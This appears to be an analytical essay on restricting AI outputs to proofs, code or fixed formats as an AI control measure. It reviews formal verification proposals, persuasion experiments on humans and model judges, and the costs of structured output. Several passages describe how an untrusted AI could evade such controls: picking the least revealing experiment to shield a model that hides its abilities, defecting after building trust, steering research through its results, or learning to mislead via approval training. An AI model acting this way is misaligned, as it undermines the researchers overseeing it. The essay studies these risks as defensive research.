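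Thinking up theorems is also less separate from proving them than the dialogue suggests. Suppose a researcher suspects that a result holds for well-behaved functions, but doesn't know which conditions it needs. She writes down five candidate conditions and submits the theorem under each of the 32 possible combinations. A 0 doesn't show that a theorem is false, so she also submits the negation of each version. She may end up with a much better theorem, even though the AI has proposed nothing. But she still had to think of the five conditions, and if the theorem needs a sixth, the box's answers won't identify it.

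### What people know how to verify

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers proofs as a defence against a different danger. It treats a language model as a predictor of text, which has to infer who or what wrote the text it is continuing. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by human masters in 1990, but by computers in 2022. Similarly, a model that has to predict a complete solution to the problem of controlling AI may infer that the most likely author is a deceptive superintelligence, and imitate it. This can be dangerous even if the model has no hostile goals of its own and is not superintelligent.

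A model might predict what a malign superintelligence would write. One defence would be to accept this risk and require every output to be a machine-checkable proof. Hubinger and colleagues reject this defence in a single paragraph. They object that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they want from a powerful AI. They also expect any checking mechanism to have weaknesses, especially if a person ever sees the output. For the rest of their analysis, they assume that looking at such a prediction is always fatal.

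That assumption is a precaution, and they offer no evidence for it. Alice's verifier also largely avoids the danger to readers, because nobody reads the proof. But hiding the proof strengthens the other objection, since the answer can no longer be a program, a design or anything else that people have to see to use. Hubinger and colleagues don't list the outputs they have in mind or estimate their value. Perhaps only a few kinds of output can be verified, but some of those, such as secure software, could be very valuable.

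### Leaving the specification to people

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) believe that people can learn to verify far more than they do now. They start from the fact that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a falsehood. They want AIs to write proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Computer hardware would run only programs that come with such a proof.

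They divide the job into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the program needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write the code.
4. Prove that the code meets the specification.

People still do the second step, with help from AI, and machines can do the others. This partly answers Yudkowsky, because the AI contributes ideas in the form of a working program, and people only have to say what the program must do. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, shows that people can prove serious software correct. Tegmark and Omohundro call the effort this takes gargantuan, but they expect AI to make such proofs fast.

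The second step is harder than some of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples suggest. They call it quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a program could satisfy that specification and still let in a thief who talked an employee into revealing a password. They also imagine biochemical design systems that produce a molecule only if it is provably safe for humans, but nobody has a formal model of the human body that could support such a proof. They postpone the hardest requirement, a formal version of "don't drive humanity extinct", and recommend starting with computer security, where people can already state many requirements precisely.

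ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, has moved in that direction too. In early 2024 it planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks its work before it takes effect. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme director's revised plan, gives two reasons for changing course. General AI systems improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building verification tools. An international agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) had already explained that the agency preferred a broader toolkit that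 future AIs could use.

Neither reason is a technical failure of formal verification. But the revised programme no longer depends on anyone adopting the gatekeeper, which was the part of the plan closest to restricting an AI's output.

Ammann expects that as AIs produce more proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. She therefore wants tools that help people express requirements they find hard to put into words, and tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such tools could make a specification much easier to audit. But an untrusted AI that selects the edge cases would influence which problems people notice.

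Miranda is happy for people to choose the questions and leave the proofs to machines. Yudkowsky thinks choosing the question is most of the work, and his safe oracle can't do it. Miranda considers it the most important thing a researcher does, and one that machines may never take over, because it depends on knowing what people want. He thinks formal language could eventually express most of what people care about, even love. He supports this by saying that probability theory is "surprisingly accommodating", which is far from a usable specification.

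In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and Miranda wrote that he didn't understand the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics. He concluded that formal checking had become more urgent, since expert review won't keep up with superhuman arguments. A formal proof would let someone in his position accept the result, but they would still need an explanation to use the idea in their own work.

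### Whether good proofs will come first

Max von Hippel, a co-founder of a company that translates requirements into formal language, groups these proposals under the name scalable formal oversight. In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, he describes the approach as using formal methods to put AI in a box. Its great advantage is that it doesn't depend on what happens inside the AI. If people can state a requirement formally, the check is as reliable as the checking software. Proofs are also getting easier to produce. In his free time, von Hippel has used an AI system called Aristotle to prove challenging theorems in information theory, linear algebra and group theory.

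His collaborator Quinn Dougherty expects AIs to become far better than people at writing proofs before they become able to cause the worst disasters. In the meantime, people could let an AI affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets their specification. Dougherty thinks an arbitrarily capable superintelligence could probably still escape through physical effects that the specification ignores, so he treats the proof requirement as one layer of defence among several. He would use it mainly for pure functions, which turn an input into an output and do nothing else. He wouldn't try to specify human values, because an AI could exploit the gaps in any such specification.

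AIs have become better at proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro report that one model proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath, a large formal collection, in 2020, and that another proved 82.6% in 2022. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that language models can now solve, in Lean, problems at the level of international student olympiads, and that two research results from 2026 went from ordinary mathematics to formal proof in hours to days. But Dougherty's bet also requires the dangerous abilities to come later than skill at proofs, which no proof benchmark can show.

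Von Hippel is less confident about the order. When a commenter worried that research on formal methods would make misaligned AIs better programmers, he replied that he shared the concern. He guessed that AI would surpass people at software engineering in less than two years, and said it was unclear whether AIs would be any good at formal methods by then. He pursues the research anyway because it offers some possibility of control.

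He also thinks the programme is unlikely to work without better tools for writing specifications, a task he calls exceedingly difficult even for experts. Another commenter objected that better tools would only move the specification gap, because checking inside a formal system cannot close it. Von Hippel said he agreed with the whole comment.

Even with a perfect specification, an AI would still have influence through its results. Von Hippel writes in a footnote, "Impactful research can steer society; the research output becomes the actuator", meaning the part of a machine that moves things. Suppose an AI correctly proves that a widely used encryption method is weak. Thousands of engineers rush to replace the method, perhaps with one that the AI already knows how to break, and the AI never has to argue for anything. No output format can prevent this, because people do research in order to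 act on the results.

### Proofs that consult human judgment

Many research questions have no formal specification because the answer depends partly on someone's judgment. Work on interactive proofs may make a few of them answerable under such restrictions. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover in a way that makes false claims very unlikely to pass.

A colour-blind man can check whether two otherwise identical balls have different colours by showing them to someone who claims to see the difference. He hides the balls behind his back, secretly swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them again. Someone who sees the difference always knows whether he swapped them. A bluffer guesses correctly half the time, so the chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds straight is about one in a million. The other person only says "swapped" or "not swapped", so the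 man never has to follow an argument.

*How to Avoid Debate*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, extends such methods to computations that consult human judgment or an external database. Earlier proposals relied on debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Debate works only if the AIs are equally able and one is truthful. The new proofs need a single AI, which doesn't have to be truthful, but they cover only two cases.

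In one case, the final answer has to stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong. Suppose an AI reports that most of 10,000 experimental records meet a standard that an expert would apply. If 8,000 of them do, a few hundred mistaken judgments make no difference, but if only 5,010 do, ten mistakes can reverse the answer. In the other case, the judgments have to follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula for which a few values determine all the rest, as two points determine a straight line. Databases can sometimes be arranged to have that structure, but there's no reason to expect a scientist's judgments to have it.

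The first condition is more promising for research, but the main worry there is systematic mistakes rather than scattered ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If most experts make the same mistake, the proportion of wrong judgments is too large for the guarantee to apply.

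Replacing the expert with another model doesn't avoid this problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that model judges agree well with people on average, but favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. An AI arguing for a false claim can exploit those biases. A model can therefore do the checking only if there is a limit on how often it accepts false claims, whatever strategy the other AI uses. An average accuracy of 95% doesn't guarantee such a limit, because a hostile AI will look for the cases the judge gets wrong.

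### Four research tasks

Barstad, in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, suggests ranking requests by how hard it would be for an AI to trick people into believing it had done what they asked. A mathematical proof is much harder to fake than most things. Barstad offers no measurements and doesn't rank other outputs in detail, but his scale separates four common research tasks quite clearly:

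| Task | What people can check | What they lose without prose | Who supplies the missing idea | How hard it is to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated lemma | The entire proof | The reason it works and other uses for the method | People choose the lemma, and the AI finds the proof | Very hard if people wrote the statement |
| Write a verified program | Every property in the specification | Reasons for the design and warnings about missing requirements | People say what it must do, and the AI works out how | Hard within the specification, easier outside it |
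| Choose among ten experiments | That the choice is on the list and, later, what that experiment found | Reasons, and suggestions for an eleventh experiment | People, who write the list | Easy |
| Propose a new direction | Almost nothing in advance | The proposal itself | People, unless they relax the restriction | Easy |

A lemma is a smaller result that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one. One example is that if a whole number a divides b × c and shares no factor with b other than 1, then a divides c. The usual proof starts with whole numbers x and y for which ax + by = 1. Multiplying by c gives acx + bcy = c. Since a divides both terms on the left (the second because a divides bc), it also divides c. If a mathematician sees only the 1 that a verifier prints to confirm the proof, she learns that the lemma is true but doesn't see this trick, which also works for polynomials.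 A mathematician allowed to read the formal proof can find the equation there, but it won't be marked as the important step.

She should write the statement herself, because AI translations are often wrong. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a 2025 benchmark for which models translated problems into Lean. Most of the translations that Lean accepted failed an automated check of their meaning, and experts then found more errors. If she already has a plan for a long proof, she might give the AI dozens of lemmas and save months. The AI can show her that the plan is wrong by proving one of the lemmas false, but it can't tell her that the plan is needlessly complicated or that a different one would prove more.

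When the answer is a program, the AI contributes more of the idea, because it chooses the algorithm. People can use a faster algorithm without understanding it if they have a proof that it gives the right answers. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel gives the example of asking an AI to build a calculator app and prove that it has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. This is much harder than it sounds, because somebody has to define "unintended" in advance.

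In practice, engineers combine proofs with weaker checks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a method for writing security software in which an AI proposes code but does not judge whether it is correct. A proof tool checks that the code meets its specification for every input. The software must then reproduce known answers exactly, communicate with independent programs such as OpenSSH, and pass timing tests. The timing tests matter because a program proved to compute the right results can still reveal a secret key by taking slightly longer for some keys than for others.

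The specification itself needs a different kind of review. *SWE-Proof* (2026) deals with machine-checked repairs to real software, where the proof is about a formal model of the program and not the repaired code. Automatic checks can show that a specification is consistent, that small changes break it, and that it holds for the software on every input tried. They can't show that it specifies the right thing, so the method uses adversarial auditors. One looks for a gap between the model and the code that runs, while others test whether the specification is too weak or gives away the repair. People who distrust the AI would need auditors that don't share its goals.

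The most useful thing an AI can tell a programmer is often that the specification is wrong, as von Hippel notes in discussing communication between AI agents. A ban on prose makes this harder to say. The AI could still prove that two requirements contradict each other, or supply an input for which the specification demands an absurd result. Barstad suggests similar signals, such as highlighting suspicious code without explaining why. He also admits that example inputs can contain text, and that pointing at anything directs people's attention, which is how magicians mislead an audience. Some mistakes also can't be shown formally, such as the lack of a backup system that nobody asked for, which doesn't contradict any requirement.

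Choosing among ten experiments conveys only about 3.3 bits, far less than a program, but it lets the AI deceive people much more easily. Suppose all ten experiments test whether AI models hide their abilities, and the AI wants to protect a model that does. It can answer with the number of the experiment least likely to expose that model, and this answer looks like any other. Running that experiment won't show what the other nine would have found.

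Researchers can partly test the AI's choices by also running a randomly chosen experiment each round, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed for research projects. If the AI's choices were no better than random, they would beat the random ones in 22 or more of 30 rounds less than 1% of the time. The test roughly doubles the number of experiments, and someone still has to judge which experiment in each pair was more informative. An AI could also build a good record and then deliberately choose badly in the one round that mattered to it. And the AI can't suggest an experiment that isn't on the list, even if it would be the best one.

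Under a strict ban on prose, the AI can't propose a new research direction, and if researchers relax the ban, Bob's objection applies. The AI could offer a formal definition of deception and ten theorems about it. A kernel can check the theorems, but not whether the definition captures what people mean by deception. If researchers adopt it, their detection tools will miss whatever it leaves out. The danger depends on how capable the AI is. People routinely judge proposals from colleagues who are somewhat cleverer than they are, and might do the same with a somewhat cleverer AI, but Bob is worried about one that can plan around their judgment.

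Barstad offers a partial way around this. People could ask for a program that generates answers in some field and test it on data that the AI has never seen. A program that accurately predicts the results of chemical reactions, for example, must contain some correct information about chemistry, even if nobody has explained it. Scientists could measure its accuracy before reading any of the code. They would then have to extract the ideas themselves, and success on the available data doesn't guarantee that the program behaves well elsewhere. The method also needs plenty of data, which a new research direction may not have.

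### Using checkable work to reach the rest

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research on making AI safe into work that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and "conceptual alignment research", which they can't evaluate that way. He is most optimistic about handing the first kind to AIs. He thinks they could do a huge amount of it, and that people could use the results to automate conceptual research safely. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he puts particular weight on experiments. A restriction to formal proofs alone would therefore exclude much of the work he has in mind, while one that also allowed code and measurements would allow a good deal of it.

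*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a plan that starts the same way. AI agents write code, run experiments and design tests, and people confirm that the agents aren't secretly pursuing goals of their own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such a plan could fail even if the agents have no hidden goals. Fuzzy tasks would introduce systematic errors that nobody detects, which could lead to a convincing safety assessment for a dangerous AI. Restricting output would help somewhat, since the agents could no longer write the assessment. But people would have to write it from many individually accurate results, and the choice of experiments would already have affected what those results suggest.

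A reader of the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work more than Carlsmith allows. The reader wanted to know how long certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed after their release, and found very different published numbers. Repeating all the measurements might not settle the matter, because the experiments may have measured different things. If the AI may return only numbers, a person has to work out what each experiment measured before choosing a number.

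## Experiments on how prose sways people and automated judges

The value of a ban on prose depends partly on how much wording can change a judge's verdict when the content is no better. Researchers have tested this on people and on language models, which developers increasingly use to grade long answers.

### Persuasive phrases in wrong mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of whether persuasion sways a grader, because flattery doesn't change how correct a solution is. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used up to 100 problems from each of six benchmarks, ranging from elementary arithmetic to university level. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote a solution with a deliberate mistake for each problem, and human reviewers confirmed that a reader could follow the reasoning. Fourteen language models then scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive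 phrase.

The phrases used seven techniques. The results below are for four of the judges on all six benchmarks, or 24 cases per technique:

| Technique | What the phrase tells the judge | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change over all 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You have approved reasoning like this before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | I made an effort, so please reward it | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
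| Identity | You value logic, and so does this solution | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has checked this | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Someone with your expertise will see the point | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Most people agree with this solution | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | I worked on this under difficult conditions | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues report averages that exclude every case in which a phrase failed or backfired. The last column, calculated from their published scores, includes those cases and shows that two of the seven techniques lower the score on average.

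The largest rise was 8%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. It gave wrong solutions to competition problems an average score of 3.88 out of 5, which rose to 4.19 when a consistency phrase was added. The initial score is more worrying than the rise. Some partial credit may be fair, but a judge that scores wrong solutions this high is failing even without persuasion.

Hwang and colleagues call GPT-4o the most robust judge, although GPT-4o mini resisted persuasion better in their comparison of all 14 judges. GPT-4o's largest rise was 4.2%, from 3.16 to 3.30, after a reciprocity phrase. Its scores rose in only 14 of 42 combinations of technique and benchmark and fell in the other 28, and the average change was a drop of about 0.7%. Adding a phrase at random would therefore have slightly lowered GPT-4o's score on average. But an AI that could try many phrases, or that developers trained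 against this judge, could learn to use only the ones that work.

Combining two techniques worked better than using one. With the judge Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, consistency and identity phrases raised scores by up to 10.6%. When the same judge compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems, solutions from the first set won 36% of the comparisons without persuasion and 42% with a consistency phrase, mostly because ties became wins. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened some techniques but not others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to increase the effect of persuasion, because it included the phrases in its reasoning.

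These are crude tricks, and a program could delete most of them. The kernel would reject a faithful formal version of any of these solutions at the mistaken step.

### Layout, labels and newer judges

Automated judges also react to formatting that people mostly ignore. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), human readers preferred answers formatted in markdown, which produces headings and bullet points, 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the five model judges preferred the markdown answers 73% to 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred them 53% of the time. Asking the judge to reason first helped here, but Hwang and colleagues found the opposite for persuasive phrases, so no single instruction seems to fix both problems.

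*The Silent Judge* (2025) found that a label can be enough to change a judge's verdict. The experiment attached invented origins to answers and then swapped them. Judges favoured answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950. They also preferred answers attributed to a human over those attributed to a language model, and ranked answers of unknown origin last. In one set of questions, the label "expert" influenced GPT-4o's verdicts even more than the label "human".

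Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, are much more capable but not clearly fairer judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of bias, including changes to an answer's emotional tone, and counts how many verdicts changed beyond what chance would explain. On average, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 14.0 verdicts in 100 and GPT-4o changed 8.7. The median for five judges from 2026 was 9.7.

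A fixed format removes layout, tone and labels with little harm to research. If a model judges the AI's answers, this is an easy precaution, even for people who see no need for formal proofs.

### AI against expert human persuaders

People are harder to test because their verdicts vary from one reading to the next and they remember the first version, so experimenters compare large groups. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

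The human persuaders could win £1,000 for performing best, and many also earned a bonus for each conversation. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | Lead of the AI |
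|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching took about eight more hours. Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They improved by about one point, which is small enough to be due to chance. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

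In the fourth experiment, listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen human canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for this charity for years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a second donation. A research group that reads an AI's reports every week would give it many more chances to persuade than one 14-minute chat, though nobody in these experiments tested whether repeated conversations add up. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger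 and colleagues (2025) found that an AI became less persuasive over repeated interactions with the same people, while humans didn't.

### Facts or ornament

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AIs to human message length and speed, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one.

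Cutting the messages by four fifths removed only about 30% of their effect, and the shortened messages still changed opinions by nearly ten points. A rule that only asks for short prose would therefore leave most of the influence in place.

A much larger set of experiments had already linked claims to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about 707 political issues, and randomly assigned each model a strategy. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, while models told to supply facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique built on long and sympathetic conversation, were both less persuasive than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information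 about the listener added less than half a point.

Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, rising to 75% among models that had been through a commercial developer's own training. These figures are correlations, because the experimenters randomised the instructions and not the claims, and a model that makes more claims may also choose better ones. In the 2026 experiments, though, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

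If facts do most of the work, an editor who strips the flattery, stories and emotional appeals from an AI's report will leave most of its influence behind. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came close to testing this directly. They recruited 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 argue against it in conversation. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a scale of 100. They then removed one ingredient at a time:

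- When they told the AI to inform people and not to persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points.
- When they told it to be brief, which halved the text, belief fell by 13.8 points.
- When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, even though it told more stories and appealed more to empathy.

Even the 3.8 points may overstate the effect of style. In a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had only chatted with the AI about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so style may have some effect that Costello and colleagues couldn't see, though it clearly isn't the main reason belief fell.

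They also replaced the conversation with a single message written for each participant, which kept about 79% of the effect. In the 2025 political experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Taking away an AI's chance to reply to objections therefore seems to remove between a fifth and a third of its influence. Any restriction to one finished file takes away that chance, even if the file can contain prose.

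The AI in *Just the Facts* was arguing against conspiracy theories, so its facts mostly supported the truth, but an AI can also persuade people with false claims. In the 2025 experiments, when Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Listeners hardly noticed false claims in the 2026 experiments, where the proportion of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their impression that the persuader had made things up. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Schoenegger and colleagues found that quiz players did better when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for right answers and worse when it argued for wrong ones. In both cases it was more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade.

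There is no sign that lying in itself helps, since a model became no more persuasive when the 2025 experimenters told it to make up information. The number of claims that the listener can't check on the spot seems to matter instead.

An AI that returns fifty plain factual sentences complies with a ban on rhetoric but keeps most of its influence. A formal proof avoids this problem, while a structured answer only reduces it, by cutting the fifty claims to one.

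### When explanations help readers catch mistakes

An AI research assistant spends more time explaining its answers than arguing for them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the experimenters reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

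Later experiments differ on how much harm explanations do. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased reliance overall, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as on right ones. The explanations did not make people's decisions more accurate, and the more persuasive explanations made them slower.

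Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems that their participants couldn't solve. They gave high school graduates questions from India's hardest engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Participants earned money for judging correctly whether each answer was right. Some saw only the answer and others also saw an explanation. The published rates imply the following:

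| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. But in their data, both raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by five points or less, so participants judged more answers correctly than they did without any explanation. Each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so differences of five or six points could easily be chance, as could the apparent benefit of seeing both sides.

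Explanations helped much more in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction answered 48.5% of questions correctly, and those who also saw its explanation answered 72.5% correctly. When the AI was wrong, 47.5% of people with explanations still reached the right answer, compared with 27.5% of those without. Explanations by human experts helped less than the AI's.

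A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, while Palod's participants had nothing to check a physics derivation against. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) supports this reading, arguing that a justification becomes a better guide to correctness when it brings in outside information suited to the subject. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

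This is a point against restricting outputs to structured answers. The LSAT participants who saw only the AI's prediction, much like a scientist who receives one option from a list, caught the fewest mistakes. Adding the model's probabilities, which a fixed format could easily include, raised their recovery from the AI's mistakes to 35% but left their overall accuracy at 47%. An explanation from an honest AI would have helped them more, though one from a hostile AI might not have. None of these experiments used an AI that was trying to hide a mistake.

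### What training on approval does

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment on whether approval training teaches an AI to look right without being right. A model answered questions about long stories and wrote programs, both before and after approval training, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the model more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the stories and 18.3% for the programs.

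In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the model had little chance to learn anything better. The training program cut each story off after about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), so at least 86% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model, a second model that stood in for human raters during training, was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good.

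Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. But they changed several things at once and didn't repeat the part with human judges. Still, the 24.1% is probably better evidence about training in which nobody can tell right answers from wrong ones than about ordinary approval training. Raters of new research are often in that position.

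The result for programs is more relevant to restricted output because the model was writing code. Chandna and colleagues examined it only briefly. They found that the setup had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They also point out that the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, with no human ratings. So a model that wrote only code and was rewarded only for passing tests still became harder for people to check. People who restrict an AI to code should trust hidden tests or proofs over their own reading of it.

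Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval can teach a model to mislead. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It also describes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs.

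In political experiments from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. They then had open models write at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the proportion of accurate claims by 2.2 points. It also made one model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The researchers selected for persuasion deliberately, but a developer who selects for approval from raters who can't check the facts may get a similar result.

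### Researchers judging research

Almost all the human judges in these experiments were online workers who spent minutes on a question they had no professional stake in. Scientists might be much harder to sway, because they know their subject, can take weeks, and can rerun an analysis that looks suspicious.

Knowing more about an issue seems to protect listeners a little. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. But both groups were members of the public discussing national policy, and the difference in knowledge between them is small compared with the difference between a layperson and a specialist.

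The closest thing to a test with experts comes from law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and a committee of experienced members and judges marked their work. The models got between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice test and failed to write acceptable judgments. The committee said some of the failed judgments were similar enough to real ones in format and tone that a non-expert might take them for professional work. A language model that graded the same texts gave substantially different marks from the committee's.

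The experts weren't fooled, but they were marking an exam and already knew what a good answer looked like, which a reviewer of new research doesn't. To measure the effect of banning prose, someone would have to give specialists a mix of sound and subtly flawed results in their own field, some with the AI's written report and others with only its code and measurements, and count how many flaws each group found. The LSAT result suggests that the group with reports might well find more flaws if the AI was honest, but if the AI had planted the flaws, its reports could steer the specialists away from them.

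## Experiments on how well models work when answers must take a fixed form

A fixed format can also make an AI worse at solving the problem. A model answering in JSON, a text format of labelled fields that software can read, must produce valid syntax as well as a correct answer. A model answering in Lean must also spell out steps that a mathematician would skip.

### The dispute over JSON

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported large drops in score when models had to answer in JSON or similar formats. It covered five models, all now old, on reasoning and classification tasks. When the instructions prescribed the JSON fields, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on school-level word problems fell from 76% to 49%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 87% to 23%. When the instructions asked for JSON without prescribing the fields, both models did about as well as in prose. Gemini 1.5 Flash's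 score barely fell with either kind of instruction.

Some of these losses had little to do with reasoning. Software couldn't read 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to the word problems. In a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo always filled in the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before working anything out. But unreadable answers don't explain all the losses, since Llama 3 8B lost 38 points on the same puzzle while nearly all its JSON was readable. On classification tasks, a fixed format often helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases.

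Kurt disputed the setup in *Say What You Mean*. He works for .txt, a company that specialises in structured output, so he has an interest in the result. He found that one set of instructions told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, listing any fields or mentioning JSON. When he reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better instructions he had written, enforcing the format raised the scores slightly, from 77% to 78%, 73% to 77% and 41% to 44%.

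Later experiments support Kurt's view that enforcement does little harm, but still find a loss. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models, which anyone can download. The models averaged 61.5% in free prose, 57.3% when the instructions asked for a format, and 55.7% when software also blocked every token that would break the format. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost nothing on average when the instructions asked for a format. But when software enforced the XML format, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

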